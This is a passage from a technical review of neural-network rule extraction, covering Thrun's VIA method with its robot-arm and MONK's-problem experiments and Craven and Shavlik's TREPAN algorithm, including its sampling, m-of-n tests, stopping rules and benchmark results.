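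For example, a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and no hidden layer might output class 1 when 4*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 3 is above zero. The seed (0.7, 0.7) is in class 1. The upper ends of both intervals can move to 1, because larger inputs only raise the sum. The lower ends can move down as long as they add up to more than 0.75. If the program lowers them in turn, by 0.1 at a time, it stops at 0.4 for both. The rule is then "if *x*₁ ≥ 0.4 and *x*₂ ≥ 0.4, the class is 1", which covers 36% of the input square. If the program lowers *x*₁ as far as possible before lowering *x*₂, it ends with "*x*₁ ≥ 0.1 and *x*₂ ≥ 0.7", which covers 27%.

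The program needs a seed outside the 36% box for its next rule, such as (0.9, 0.2). If it starts with *x*₂, the lower end goes to 0 and the condition on *x*₂ drops out. The lower end for *x*₁ can then fall to 0.8. The new rule, "if *x*₁ ≥ 0.8, the class is 1", covers 20% of the square, but more than half of that lies inside the earlier box, so the rule adds only 8 percentage points. Rules grown from different seeds often overlap like this, but they can't contradict each other because VIA has proved them all.

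A box may also stop growing too early, because VIA sometimes fails to prove a true rule and the search handles that failure the same way as a real class boundary.

### Splitting the whole space

The splitting search keeps a list of unproved rules. The list starts with only the two most general, "every input is in class C" and "no input is in class C". When VIA proves a rule, the program removes it from the list along with the opposite claim about the same region. When VIA fails, the program replaces the rule with narrower ones that together cover the same region, for instance by cutting the box in two. If the list becomes empty, the proved rules cover the entire input space.

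The five-feature perceptron with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9 is small enough to split by hand. Over all inputs its net input runs from −13 to 5, so neither of the opening rules holds. A cut on *x*₁ settles half the space, because the net input is at most −1 when *x*₁ is false. The other half needs further cuts on *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₅. The search ends with seven rules, of which three are for class 1:

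- *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃
- *x*₁, *x*₂, not *x*₃, not *x*₅
- *x*₁, not *x*₂, *x*₃, not *x*₅

Because the pieces of a split never overlap, some rules are longer than they need to be. "*x*₁, *x*₂, not *x*₅" is valid on its own, but the search returns it with "not *x*₃" attached, because another piece already covers the cases where *x*₃ is true. A poor choice of cuts can also add rules. Since *x*₄ has no effect on the class, a program that cut on *x*₄ first would do all the work twice and return 14 rules.

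The splitting always ends with binary features, at worst at single inputs, for which VIA is exact, but it usually doesn't end with real-valued features. A box that the class boundary runs through contains inputs of both classes, so neither rule about it is true. Unless the cut follows the boundary, at least one of the smaller boxes also contains both classes. Thrun used the growing search for his experiment with real-valued inputs.

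### Safe and unsafe positions of a robot arm

The experiment concerned the Mitsubishi RV-M1, a five-joint robot arm that stands on a table. Some combinations of joint angles would drive the arm into the table and damage it. Thrun trained a network on 8,192 examples to predict, from the joint angles, the three coordinates of the arm's tip and the angle between its hand and the table. A joint setting counts as SAFE if the predicted tip height is at or above the table top, and UNSAFE otherwise.

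According to the paper, the network had four input, five hidden and four output units. Four outputs fit the description, but the arm's five joints suggest five inputs, as do the rules, which start with limits on all five joint angles. The numbers of input and hidden units may be swapped, but nothing in the paper confirms or rules this out.

One seed was the joint setting (30°, 80°, 20°, 60°, −20°). The box around it had ten limits, a lower and an upper one for each joint angle *a*₁ to *a*₅. VIA allowed the program to remove eight of them, which left:

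if *a*₂ ≤ 90.5° and *a*₃ ≤ 27.3°, then SAFE

This rule covers 17.1% of all joint settings by volume, and Thrun reports that the search often found rules this general. The rule leaves the base joint, *a*₁, free, as a good rule about height should, because that joint swings the arm around without raising or lowering it. It also leaves *a*₄ and *a*₅ free, so when its conditions hold, no movement of those two joints can bring the predicted height below the table.

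The proof concerns the predicted height, not the real one. Thrun calls the network a "considerably accurate" model of the arm but gives no error figure. Close to the table, a small error could make the network label a collision SAFE, and a proved rule would reproduce that mistake. Trigonometry gives the tip's true position for any joint angles, so Thrun could have compared the network's predictions with the true values, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison.

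### Ten thousand rules for 84% of the space

To build a set of rules, the program drew joint settings at random and grew a new box whenever no existing rule covered the setting it had drawn. Thrun reports the average coverage per rule and the coverage of all the rules together, counting both SAFE and UNSAFE rules. Dividing each increase in total coverage by the number of rules added gives the last column:

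| Rules | Average coverage per rule | Total coverage | New coverage per added rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% | 3.0% |
| First 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% | 0.20% |
| First 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% | 0.015% |
| First 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% | 0.0025% |

The rules overlap heavily. Ten boxes of 9.79% each would have covered almost the whole space if they had not overlapped, but the first ten rules covered less than a third of it. With 10,000 rules, a joint setting covered by at least one rule is covered by about 40 on average. Every new seed lay outside the existing boxes, but most of the box grown from it overlapped earlier ones.

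Thrun also writes that 11 rules, on average, cover more than half the space, but in the table even the first 100 rules cover only 47.8%. The claim might hold for the 11 best rules picked from a larger set, but he doesn't describe any such selection.

The new coverage per rule falls steeply because later seeds tend to lie closer to the class boundary. Early seeds often land deep inside a class, where a box has room to grow. As the rules fill the interior, a growing share of the uncovered settings have the tip close to the table top, where a box soon runs into the boundary. Thrun observed that rules grown from such settings were rather specific. He concludes that no finite number of rules will cover the space completely, because the boundary is highly nonlinear.

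Even a straight boundary causes the problem if it slopes. In the two-input example, the boundary is the diagonal line *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 0.75, and a set of boxes can only approximate it with a staircase. Every step leaves a small triangle uncovered. Halving the step width halves the total uncovered area but requires about twice as many boxes.

Shrinking the gap takes many more boxes when there are more inputs. If *d* inputs affect the class and the boundary slopes with respect to all of them, halving the gap takes roughly 2^(*d*−1) times as many boxes, or eight times as many for *d* = 4. In the arm experiment, increasing the number of rules from 100 to 10,000 reduced the uncovered share from 52.2% to 15.6%. Some of that gap may come from true rules that VIA failed to prove, but the figures don't separate the two causes.

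Measuring coverage by volume probably also makes the rules look more useful than they are. It weights all joint settings equally, but an arm that picks up objects from a table spends much of its time with its tip just above the surface. The search found its most specific rules for those settings, where an operator most needs to know whether a movement is safe.

### The MONK's problems

Thrun also ran VIA on networks trained for the MONK's problems, a set of three small classification tasks. In Thrun, Bala and colleagues (1991), in *The MONK's Problems*, advocates of different learning algorithms compared their methods on these tasks. Each one involves imaginary robots described by six features: head shape, body shape, whether the robot is smiling, what it is holding, jacket colour, and whether it has a tie. There are 432 possible robots. The learners trained on a sample, and the comparison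 then tested them on all 432:

| Problem | Robots in the class | Training examples | Network accuracy | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head and body have the same shape, or the jacket is red | 124 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | Exactly two of the six features have their first value | 169 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | Jacket is green and robot holds a sword, or jacket is not blue and body is not octagonal | 122, about 5% of them mislabelled | 93.1% | 97.2% |

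Weight decay modifies the training procedure to keep the weights small. The "first value" in problem 2 is the one listed first for each feature, such as "round" for the head or "red" for the jacket.

Thrun's 1995 paper reports in one sentence that VIA "successfully extracted compact target concepts using the originally published weight sets". The details are in the 1993 Bonn report, *Extracting Provably Correct Rules from Artificial Neural Networks*. Thrun's 1991 announcement of the comparison, *International Comparison of Learning Algorithms*, includes a table of contents that lists the networks' weight matrices as part of the published report. Thrun had therefore trained these networks before he published VIA, so he is unlikely to have shaped them to suit the method.

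The first two networks classify all 432 robots correctly, so an exact description of either network also describes the target class exactly. For problem 3, the two networks' accuracies of 97.2% and 93.1% correspond to 12 and 30 wrong answers. A complete set of proved rules for either network would include those errors, so it could not match the target class. Thrun doesn't distinguish between the three problems in his sentence.

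Problem 2 is the most interesting one for rule extraction because the network learned something that ID3, a standard decision-tree learner, missed. ID3 scored only 67.9%, while always answering "no" would have scored 67.1%. "And" rules are a clumsy way to write down what the network learned, since it takes 15 of them, one for each pair of features, each with six conditions.

The same class can be written as a single linear constraint requiring that the number of features with their first value equals 2. VIA can test a rule of this form, but the proof might fail because the linear program would also have to cover impossible robots, such as one in which each of the six features has its first value to the extent of one third.

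### The limits Thrun named

A rule search has to solve VIA's linear programs many times over. For the network size given in the paper, one round takes 36 linear programs. If growing a box takes 100 tests, or ten steps for each of its ten limits, and each test needs only one round, ten thousand rules would require 36 million linear programs. Thrun doesn't give the step size or any running times, but he reports that VIA converged reasonably fast in all his experiments and that he extracted rules from larger networks "in reasonable amounts of time". He expected searches without domain knowledge to be slow, but noted that VIA could be combined with a more efficient search method that Craven and Shavlik had published in 1994.

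The rule language is also limited to linear conditions, and Thrun wanted to extend it. The height of the robot arm's tip depends on sines and cosines of the joint angles. One trigonometric inequality describes the safe settings exactly, while 10,000 boxes still leave out 15.6% of the space. The tutorial notes *Understanding the data* describe VIA's rules as numerous and too specific, and add the question "Has not been used much?"

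Thrun nevertheless considered VIA promising for deep networks, those with many hidden layers. When a method approximates each layer, errors can build up from one layer to the next, whereas a rule that VIA proves is true however many layers there are. But VIA loses information between layers, so it may be able to prove fewer rules in deeper networks. Two decades later, Zilke knew of no rule-extraction algorithm that anyone had explicitly tested on deep networks (*Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*).

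Finally, Thrun questioned whether any technique could ever turn arbitrary networks into rule sets that are both accurate and compact, and wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description". For some networks, the algorithm in *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) uses the weights to produce a list of rules that gives the same prediction as the network on every input, but such a list can still be far too long to read.

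## TREPAN, 1994 to 1996: growing a decision tree by asking the network

Thrun suggested combining VIA with Craven and Shavlik's 1994 method, which relied on subset queries. VIA can answer some of these queries. But Craven and Shavlik soon gave up subset queries, and their next method, TREPAN, uses only membership queries.

### From subset queries to membership queries

Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated rule extraction as a learning problem rather than a search problem. A learner looks at how the network classifies particular inputs and builds a description that fits, instead of testing candidate rules one by one. The paper gives algorithms for "and" rules and for m-of-n rules, which were more efficient than conventional searches in its experiments. The tutorial notes *Understanding the data* call the method REAL,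 for "Rule Extraction As Learning", and *RGANN* (2010) describes it as extracting "and" rules using two oracles.

In the thesis, Craven gives three reasons for changing to membership queries:

- They are simpler and cheaper to answer.
- Almost any learned model can answer them, including an ensemble (several models that vote) or a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no weights to analyse.
- The available ways of answering subset queries, VIA among them, may confirm only rules that are narrower than necessary.

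Craven also replaced rules with a decision tree. A set of rules leaves some inputs uncovered, and these gaps become harder to find as the set grows, whereas a tree assigns every input to a leaf. Finding the leaves where the tree often disagrees with the network is much easier than finding gaps in a rule set. A tree can also start as a single leaf and grow one test at a time, so the user can decide how much complexity to accept in return for fidelity.

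A TREPAN tree for Thrun's robot arm would give an answer for every joint setting, but it would not prove any of those answers.

### How the tree grows

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, published TREPAN in 1996, and Craven and Shavlik also put the software online. The name stands for "Trees parroting networks", though Craven says that its metaphorical sense was the real inspiration (a trepan is a surgical saw for opening the skull). Craven's thesis, from the same year, revises several parts of the algorithm. In the thesis version, TREPAN works as follows:

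1. Run the network on every training example and replace the example's true label with the network's answer.
2. Start with a tree that is a single leaf, labelled with the most common answer.
3. Pick the leaf that offers the most room for improvement in fidelity.
4. Choose a test for that leaf and give it two branches, each ending in a new leaf.
5. For each new leaf, gather the training examples that reach it. If there are too few, make up more inputs that would reach it and run the network on them.
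6. Label the new leaf with the most common class in this sample. Unless the sample suggests that the network puts everything there in one class, add the leaf to the queue for further splitting.
7. Return to step 3 until the queue is empty or the tree has reached its size limit.

Step 1 makes the network's answers the target the tree has to match. Step 5 is the main difference from C4.5 and similar algorithms, which have only the training examples. With 300 patients and four rounds of even splits, about 19 patients reach each node, and a choice based on 19 patients may easily be wrong. TREPAN sets a minimum sample size, which was 10,000 in most of the thesis's experiments, so it would add 9,981 inputs before labelling the node or choosing a test for it. These inputs contain no new information about patients, but they help because the tree has to imitate the network, and the network will classify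 any input.

### Modelling where the data lie

TREPAN picks its extra inputs mainly from the parts of the input space where real cases are likely to occur, because in many problems no small tree can match the network equally well everywhere. If the tree should match equally well everywhere, Craven considers it reasonable to pick the inputs evenly from the whole region that leads to a leaf.

These inputs can be real but unlabelled cases. Molecular biologists, for example, have large amounts of uncharacterised DNA sequence that the network can classify. By default, however, TREPAN builds a simple model of each feature from the training data and draws artificial inputs from these models.

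For a feature with discrete values, the model is the frequency of each value in the training data. For a continuous feature, TREPAN uses a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on each of the *m* training values μⱼ and averages the curves:

f(*x*) = (1/*m*) Σⱼ (1 / (σ√(2π))) e^(−(*x* − μⱼ)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/√*m*

(The thesis prints the exponent as −((*x* − μⱼ)/2σ)², which would make the total probability √2 instead of 1.) To draw a value from this density, a program can pick a training example at random and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to its value. With 100 examples σ is 0.1, and with 10,000 it is 0.01, so the model follows the data more closely as the number of examples grows.

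The width σ does not adjust to a feature's units. A width of 0.1 smooths a feature that runs from 0 to 1, but for cholesterol levels near 200 it would do little more than reproduce the training values. The formula therefore suits features that are already on a similar scale.

Modelling each feature separately loses the connections between features. Suppose half of the patients are women and 5% of all patients are pregnant. If the model draws sex and pregnancy independently, 2.5% of the artificial patients will be pregnant men. The network will classify them, and the tree may then use some of its tests to match those classifications.

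TREPAN reduces this problem by refitting the distributions further down the tree. If one test separates men from women, the training examples in the men's branch include no pregnancies, and a distribution fitted to them will produce none. But a distribution fitted at a deep node is based on few examples and may be worse than the one it replaces.

To decide whether a node needs a new model, TREPAN compares the training examples at the node with those at the nearest ancestor that has its own model. It compares each feature separately, leaving out those already constrained by tests higher in the tree. It uses a χ² test for discrete features and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples of a continuous quantity, for the others. If any feature differs significantly, the node gets a new model. Otherwise it keeps the ancestor's.

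With many features, one will often seem to differ by chance, so TREPAN divides the overall significance level, 0.10 in the thesis, by the number of comparisons. With 50 features, each difference must be significant at 0.002. A node with few examples will rarely meet that threshold, so it will usually keep the model based on more data.

### Drawing an input that reaches a given node

An artificial input is useful at a node only if it would reach that node, so it must have the right outcome on every test along the path. This is easy to ensure when each test uses a single feature, because TREPAN can restrict each feature's distribution to the permitted range and sample from the result.

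An input can pass or fail an m-of-n test in different ways. For example, it can pass 2-of-{*x*₂, *x*₃, not *x*₅} by meeting any two of the conditions, and fail by breaking any two. (In general, failing takes *n* − *m* + 1 broken conditions.) TREPAN calculates each condition's probability under the current distributions, picks one with a chance proportional to that probability, and restricts that feature accordingly. It repeats this until the required outcome is guaranteed, then draws a value for every feature.

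Craven gives an example with two features. At first *x*₁ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and *x*₂ is true or false with equal chance. The path to the node requires *x*₁ to be above 0.4 and the input to pass 1-of-{*x*₁ below 0.6, *x*₂ true}.

The first requirement leaves *x*₁ uniform between 0.4 and 1, so "*x*₁ below 0.6" has probability 1/3, and "*x*₂ true" has probability 1/2. These add up to 5/6, so TREPAN picks "*x*₁ below 0.6" with probability (1/3)/(5/6) = 2/5 and "*x*₂ true" with probability 3/5. In Craven's run it picks "*x*₂ true" and then draws 0.65 for *x*₁.

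Craven writes that this procedure draws from the joint distribution of the features, given that the constraints hold. It comes close but is not exact. When TREPAN picks "*x*₂ true", *x*₂ is always true, and when it picks "*x*₁ below 0.6", *x*₂ is still true half the time. Overall, *x*₂ is true in 3/5 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 80% of the inputs. The correct figure is the probability of "*x*₂ true" divided by the probability of passing the test, or (1/2)/(2/3) = 75%. The full comparison is:

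| Input | Correct share | Share that TREPAN draws |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ below 0.6 and *x*₂ true | 25% | 40% |
| *x*₁ at least 0.6 and *x*₂ true | 50% | 40% |
| *x*₁ below 0.6 and *x*₂ false | 25% | 20% |

TREPAN can generate an input that meets both conditions whichever condition it picks, so it generates such inputs too often. For any 1-of-n test with conditions on different features, the procedure weights each input by the number of conditions it meets.

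Drawing *x*₁ and *x*₂ freely and discarding the inputs that fail the test would correct the bias. Here that would take 1.5 draws per usable input on average, but far more when few inputs pass. The bias can affect which tests TREPAN chooses and which leaves it splits. It does not distort the fidelity figures in Craven's experiments, because those use real examples held back from the extraction.

### Why a feature may not recur in m-of-n tests

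TREPAN never uses the same feature in two m-of-n tests on one path. Without this restriction, the sampler could get stuck. Suppose a path required an input to pass three tests:

- 1-of-{*a*, *b*}
- 1-of-{not *a*, *c*}
- 1-of-{not *a*, not *c*}

If the sampler satisfies the first test by making *a* true, the other two require *c* to be both true and false. It must instead make *a* false and *b* true. In this example a program could back up and try again, but with many such tests the problem becomes Boolean satisfiability, the task of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of "or" conditions. That problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

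TREPAN does not let two m-of-n tests on the same path share a feature, so the sampler can handle each test separately. Craven adds that this restriction makes trees easier to read, because readers don't have to work out how two such tests interact. It also excludes some compact trees. For example, "exactly one of *a* and *b*" is true when 1-of-{*a*, *b*} holds and 2-of-{*a*, *b*} does not, but TREPAN cannot put both tests on the same path. It has to complete the condition with single-feature tests, which are allowed to repeat a feature.

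### Choosing the leaf to split

Most tree learners finish one branch before starting the next. When the data are fixed and each decision depends only on the node in question, the order makes no difference to the final tree. It matters for TREPAN because the tree has a size limit. TREPAN therefore always splits the leaf *N* with the highest value of:

f(*N*) = reach(*N*) × (1 − fidelity(*N*))

Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf. TREPAN calculates it by multiplying the shares that follow each branch on the way down. Fidelity here covers only the inputs at that leaf.

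A leaf that receives half of all inputs and agrees with the network on 95% of them has a score of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. Another leaf receives only 10% of the inputs but agrees on 60% of them, so its score is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and TREPAN splits this second leaf first.

The score is the share of all inputs that reach that leaf and that the tree classifies differently from the network, so the scores of all the leaves add up to the tree's total disagreement with the network. Splitting a leaf can reduce this disagreement by at most the leaf's score, and may reduce it by much less if the network's class boundary there is too intricate for a few tests to capture. Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, say they grow trees in this order so that the user can control the tree's size by stopping at any point.

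### Building an m-of-n test

To choose a test, TREPAN finds the best test on a single feature and then tries to extend it. A single-feature test checks either whether a feature has a certain value, such as whether the colour is red, or whether a number is above a threshold. The possible thresholds are the midpoints between neighbouring values in the node's training examples where the two neighbours belong to different classes. Fayyad and Irani proved in 1992 that the threshold with the highest information gain always lies between two such neighbours.

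The best single-feature test becomes the seed of an m-of-n test. TREPAN then applies two operations, which Murphy and Pazzani had introduced in their 1991 tree learner ID2-of-3:

- Add a condition and keep *m* the same, so that 2-of-{*a*, *b*} becomes 2-of-{*a*, *b*, *c*}. The test becomes easier to pass.
- Add a condition and raise *m* by one, so that 2-of-{*a*, *b*} becomes 3-of-{*a*, *b*, *c*}. The test becomes harder to pass.

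Craven's five-feature perceptron, whose class 1 is "*x*₁, and 2-of-{*x*₂, *x*₃, not *x*₅}", is an example. Suppose that the tree has already split on *x*₁, that TREPAN is choosing a test for the branch where *x*₁ is true, and that all inputs are equally likely. The seed might be *x*₂, with an information gain of 0.19 bits. Adding *x*₃ gives 1-of-{*x*₂, *x*₃} or 2-of-{*x*₂, *x*₃}, depending on the operation, and either test raises the gain to 0.31 bits. One more step from either test can give 2-of-{*x*₂, *x*₃, not *x*₅}, which separates the classes perfectly, with a gain of 1 bit.

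ID2-of-3 uses hill climbing, which keeps only the best test found so far and stops when no single change improves it. The thesis version of TREPAN uses a beam search that keeps the best two. Craven justifies this with the example of a class defined by 2-of-{not *x*₁, not *x*₂, not *x*₃}. The tests "*x*₁" and "not *x*₁" divide the data in the same way and have the same gain, so hill climbing has to pick one arbitrarily as its starting point. Craven writes that it will miss the target if it picks "*x*₁".

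But from *x*₁ the search can reach 2-of-{*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃}. An input fails this test exactly when at least two of the three features are false, so the test makes the same split as the target, with the branches swapped. This always works for true-or-false features. Every m-of-n test has a mirror image made of the opposite conditions, and if the two operations can reach a test from one seed, they can reach its mirror image from the opposite seed.

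Keeping two tests can still help when improvement takes more than one step. At the root of the perceptron's tree, the best seed is *x*₁, with a gain of 0.311. The best one-step extensions, such as 2-of-{*x*₁, *x*₂}, have a gain of only 0.298, so hill climbing stops at *x*₁. A search that also keeps 2-of-{*x*₁, *x*₂} can go on to 2-of-{*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃}, which has the same gain as *x*₁, and then to 3-of-{*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, not *x*₅}, with a gain of 0.586. The tree then needs only one more test, on *x*₁, to match the perceptron exactly. But the tree that begins with *x*₁ also needs two tests, so the much higher gain at the root does not produce a smaller tree.

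TREPAN can also undo an earlier step by adding the opposite of a condition that is already in the test. Exactly one of *x*₃ and "not *x*₃" is true for any input, so 2-of-{*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, not *x*₃} means the same as 1-of-{*x*₁, *x*₂}, and TREPAN replaces it with the shorter form. TREPAN doesn't allow a test to contain two conditions if one implies the other, as "*x*₃ above 0.8" implies "*x*₃ above 0.5".

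With thousands of inputs and many possible conditions, some additions will raise the gain slightly by chance, so TREPAN accepts a change only if a χ² test, at a significance level of 0.05, finds that the new test divides the sample differently from the old one. When the search ends, TREPAN goes through the conditions in the order it added them and drops any whose removal doesn't reduce the gain, either leaving *m* as it is or lowering it by one.

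### Stopping and pruning

A node can stay a leaf if the network seems to put every input that reaches it in the same class. TREPAN decides this with a confidence interval. If a share *p̂* of *n* sampled inputs belongs to the most common class, the lower confidence limit for the true share is:

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *z* sets the confidence level. It is 1.645 for 95% and 2.326 for 99%, because only the lower limit matters. If all the sampled inputs are in one class, *p̂* is 1. The square root then reduces to *z*/2*n*, the two *z*²/2*n* terms cancel, and the limit becomes 1/(1 + *z*²/*n*). TREPAN requires the limit to be at least 1 − ε, where ε is the share of exceptions the user will tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the necessary sample size:

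*n* = *z*²(1 − ε)/ε

| Confidence | ε | Inputs needed, all in one class |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 52 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 103 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 536 |

If the sample is too small, TREPAN draws more inputs until it has enough or until the network puts one in another class. A single exception sends the node to the queue for splitting. With 10,000 inputs at every node and 99% confidence, the sample is large enough for any ε above about 0.0005, so a node passes only if the network puts all 10,000 in the same class. The test is still statistical and depends on the distribution TREPAN samples from, whereas a VIA proof covers every input in the region.

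The size limit also stops growth. TREPAN produces a series of trees, each with one more test than the last. If the user sets aside validation examples, TREPAN measures each tree's fidelity on them and returns the tree with the highest fidelity, which may be smaller than the limit.

C4.5 and CART, another widely used tree learner, instead grow a tree that is too large and then cut it back, because a test may be useless on its own but valuable once others follow it. For example, if the target is "exactly one of *a* and *b*" and all four combinations are equally likely, neither feature has any information gain alone, so a learner that stops when the gain is zero never makes a first split.

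Craven prefers to stop early to keep the tree small, and reports that TREPAN does not seem to have this problem in practice. One explanation is that m-of-n tests combine several features at once. In the same example, 1-of-{*a*, *b*} has a gain of 0.31 bits, although TREPAN finds it only if *a* or *b* is the seed.

At the end, TREPAN merges any subtree whose leaves all have the same class into a single leaf. Such subtrees arise because a test can be informative without changing the predicted class. For example, it might split a node where 75% of inputs are in class 1 into one where 60% are and one where 90% are, and both new leaves would still predict class 1. Merging them makes the tree smaller without changing its predictions.

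### The cost of a node

Craven works out how the computing time for one node grows in the worst case. Let *m* be the number of inputs in the sample, *n* the number of features, *v* the largest number of values that a discrete feature can take, and *d* the node's depth in the tree. (In this analysis *m* and *n* have nothing to do with m-of-n tests.)

Building the test takes most of the time, and its cost is the product of three factors:

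- Evaluating one candidate test takes time proportional to *mnv*, because the program applies up to *nv* conditions to each of *m* inputs.
- Each round of the search considers up to about *mn* changes, since a continuous feature may have as many as *m* thresholds.
- The search may last for *nv* rounds, until the test includes almost every possible condition.

The total time is O(*m*²*n*³*v*²), so it grows at most in proportion to this product. Doubling the sample can quadruple the time, and doubling the number of features can multiply it by eight. Drawing the sample takes O(*dm*²*nv* + *dmn*²*v*²) time, which is no greater as long as the tree's depth does not exceed the number of features. If TREPAN uses only single-feature tests, the time per node falls to O(*dm*²*n*).

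These powers are high, but the bound still grows far more slowly than the 3ⁿ candidates in a search for "and" rules. Going from 20 features to 40 multiplies TREPAN's bound by eight and the number of candidate rules by about 3.5 billion. The network's size affects only the time it takes to classify an input, which the analysis treats as constant. A tree with 31 tests has 63 nodes, so at 10,000 inputs per node it takes at most 630,000 runs of the network, not counting any extra queries for the stopping test.

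The bound covers one node and doesn't show how many nodes a tree needs for a given fidelity. Craven looks for an answer in learning theory but finds only partial ones. A result Bshouty proved in 1993 implies that membership queries are enough to efficiently learn any decision tree over true-or-false features, to any chosen fidelity and with any chosen probability of success. TREPAN has no such guarantee. However, Bshouty's algorithm returns a three-level circuit of "and" and "or" operations instead of a tree, and its running time depends on the size of the smallest tree that matches the function exactly, which may be enormous for a trained network.

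### The conference paper and the thesis

The name TREPAN covers two somewhat different algorithms, and the two 1996 texts also report experiments with different settings:

| | Craven and Shavlik's conference paper | Craven's thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Measure for choosing tests | gain ratio | information gain |
| Search for m-of-n tests | hill climbing | beam search of width two |
| Feature distributions | fitted to the training data | refitted at a node if they differ significantly |
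| Minimum sample for a split | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
| Largest tree | 15 tests | 31 tests |
| Significance level for the stopping test | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The thesis column lists the settings for the thesis's classification problems. Gain ratio is the variant of information gain that C4.5 uses to correct a bias towards tests with many outcomes. TREPAN's tests all have two outcomes, so Craven dropped the correction. The limits of 15 and 31 tests are the sizes of complete trees with four and five levels of tests.

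Of these changes, the larger sample adds the most computing time. By Craven's bound, using ten times as many inputs can make choosing a single test take up to 100 times as long.

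## What the TREPAN experiments found

Craven tested the thesis version of TREPAN on eight problems, six of which were classification tasks. For the other two, he used networks that other researchers had built without intending to extract rules from them.

### Six classification tasks

| Task | Question | Examples | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | Does this stretch of bacterial DNA encode a protein? | 20,000 | 64 | 2 |
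| Heart disease | Does this patient have heart disease? | 303 | 13 | 2 |
| Word stress | What stress does this letter of an English word get? | 5,438 | 7 | 5 |
| Promoters | Is this stretch of DNA a promoter, a site where the cell starts copying a gene? | 468 | 57 | 2 |
| Telephone faults | What is wrong with this local telephone line? | 2,686 | 23 | 3 |
| Voting | Which party does this member of the US House belong to? | 435 | 15 | 2 |

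Craven used ten-fold cross-validation on five of the tasks. He split the examples into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, repeated this for every part, and averaged the results. For protein coding he used four parts and kept DNA from the same or similar genes in the same part, so no classifier could score well by matching test examples to near-copies in the training data.

Most of the networks had a single hidden layer, and some had none. For the telephone task, however, TREPAN had to describe ensembles of 20 networks, with about 10,800 weights and biases per ensemble.

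The baselines were two tree learners, C4.5 and ID2-of-3+, both trained on the true labels. ID2-of-3+ is Craven's improved version of ID2-of-3 and builds m-of-n tests with the same search as TREPAN, so m-of-n tests alone can't explain any advantage TREPAN has over it.

The table gives accuracy and, in the last column, TREPAN's fidelity, all in per cent:

| Task | Network | TREPAN | C4.5 | ID2-of-3+ | Fidelity |
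|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 93.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 | 94.1 |
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 83.2 | 74.6 | 76.2 | 96.0 |
| Word stress | 87.2 | 83.9 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 91.0 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 87.4 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 89.1 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3 | 63.3 | 60.7 | 60.4 | 89.3 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 90.8 | 96.8 |

(The summary of the same chapter prints 97.7% as the fidelity for voting.)

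TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all six tasks and ID2-of-3+'s on five. The lead over both was statistically significant at the 5% level for protein coding, heart disease and telephone faults. For voting, TREPAN's trees classified about two more members of Congress correctly than ID2-of-3+'s. ID2-of-3+ was significantly more accurate on word stress, which Craven attributes to the limit of 31 tests per tree, since fidelity on that task kept rising as the trees grew.

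The significance tests are somewhat too likely to find a difference, because they treat the results from the ten parts as independent even though any two training sets share eight ninths of their examples.

Craven chose these six tasks because networks did better on them than tree learners, so the results apply only to problems of this kind. TREPAN's trees recovered between 43% (promoters) and 87% (heart disease) of the network's lead over C4.5.

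The fidelity figures need a baseline too, because two classifiers that are usually right will usually agree. On protein coding, if the network and C4.5's tree made their mistakes independently, they would agree on about 86% of the sequences. They would probably agree more often than that, since both can misclassify the same difficult sequences. Craven gives fidelity only for TREPAN, so the table doesn't show how close a tree learned without the network would come to TREPAN's 94.1%.

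With two classes, one of the tree and the network must be right whenever they disagree, so how often each was right can be calculated from their disagreement rate and the difference in their accuracy. On promoters they disagreed on 10.9% of the examples, and the network's accuracy was 3.2 points higher, so the network was right and the tree wrong on about 7.1% of the examples, and the tree was right and the network wrong on about 3.9%. On all four two-class tasks, the tree was right in at least a third of the disagreements. Many of TREPAN's failures to copy the network are therefore cases that the network got wrong.

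There is also some evidence from outside Wisconsin. *Building Credit-Risk Evaluation Expert Systems Using Neural Network Rule Extraction* compares four extraction methods on three credit-scoring data sets and reports that TREPAN was one of the three methods that produced very concise descriptions with high accuracy.

### How large the trees were

Craven judged how easy a tree is to understand by counting its tests and the feature references in those tests. He assumed that simpler descriptions are easier to understand, other things being equal, and did not try the trees out on readers. A single-feature test has one reference and an m-of-n test has *n*. C4.5 uses only single-feature tests, so its two counts are the same.

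| Task | C4.5: tests | ID2-of-3+: tests / references | TREPAN: tests / references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 153.3 | 63.3 / 344.3 | 9.0 / 70.5 |
| Heart disease | 15.5 | 13.0 / 37.2 | 10.7 / 24.4 |
| Word stress | 87.8 | 137.0 / 258.0 | 26.2 / 68.8 |
| Promoters | 7.0 | 13.2 / 41.3 | 11.7 / 105.5 |
| Telephone faults | 35.0 | 215.0 / 475.5 | 9.5 / 26.3 |
| Voting | 11.2 | 7.1 / 14.5 | 11.5 / 29.7 |

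(For ID2-of-3+ on telephone faults, one of the thesis's tables prints 109.9 references and another 475.5. Only the larger number is possible, because 215 tests need at least 215 references.)

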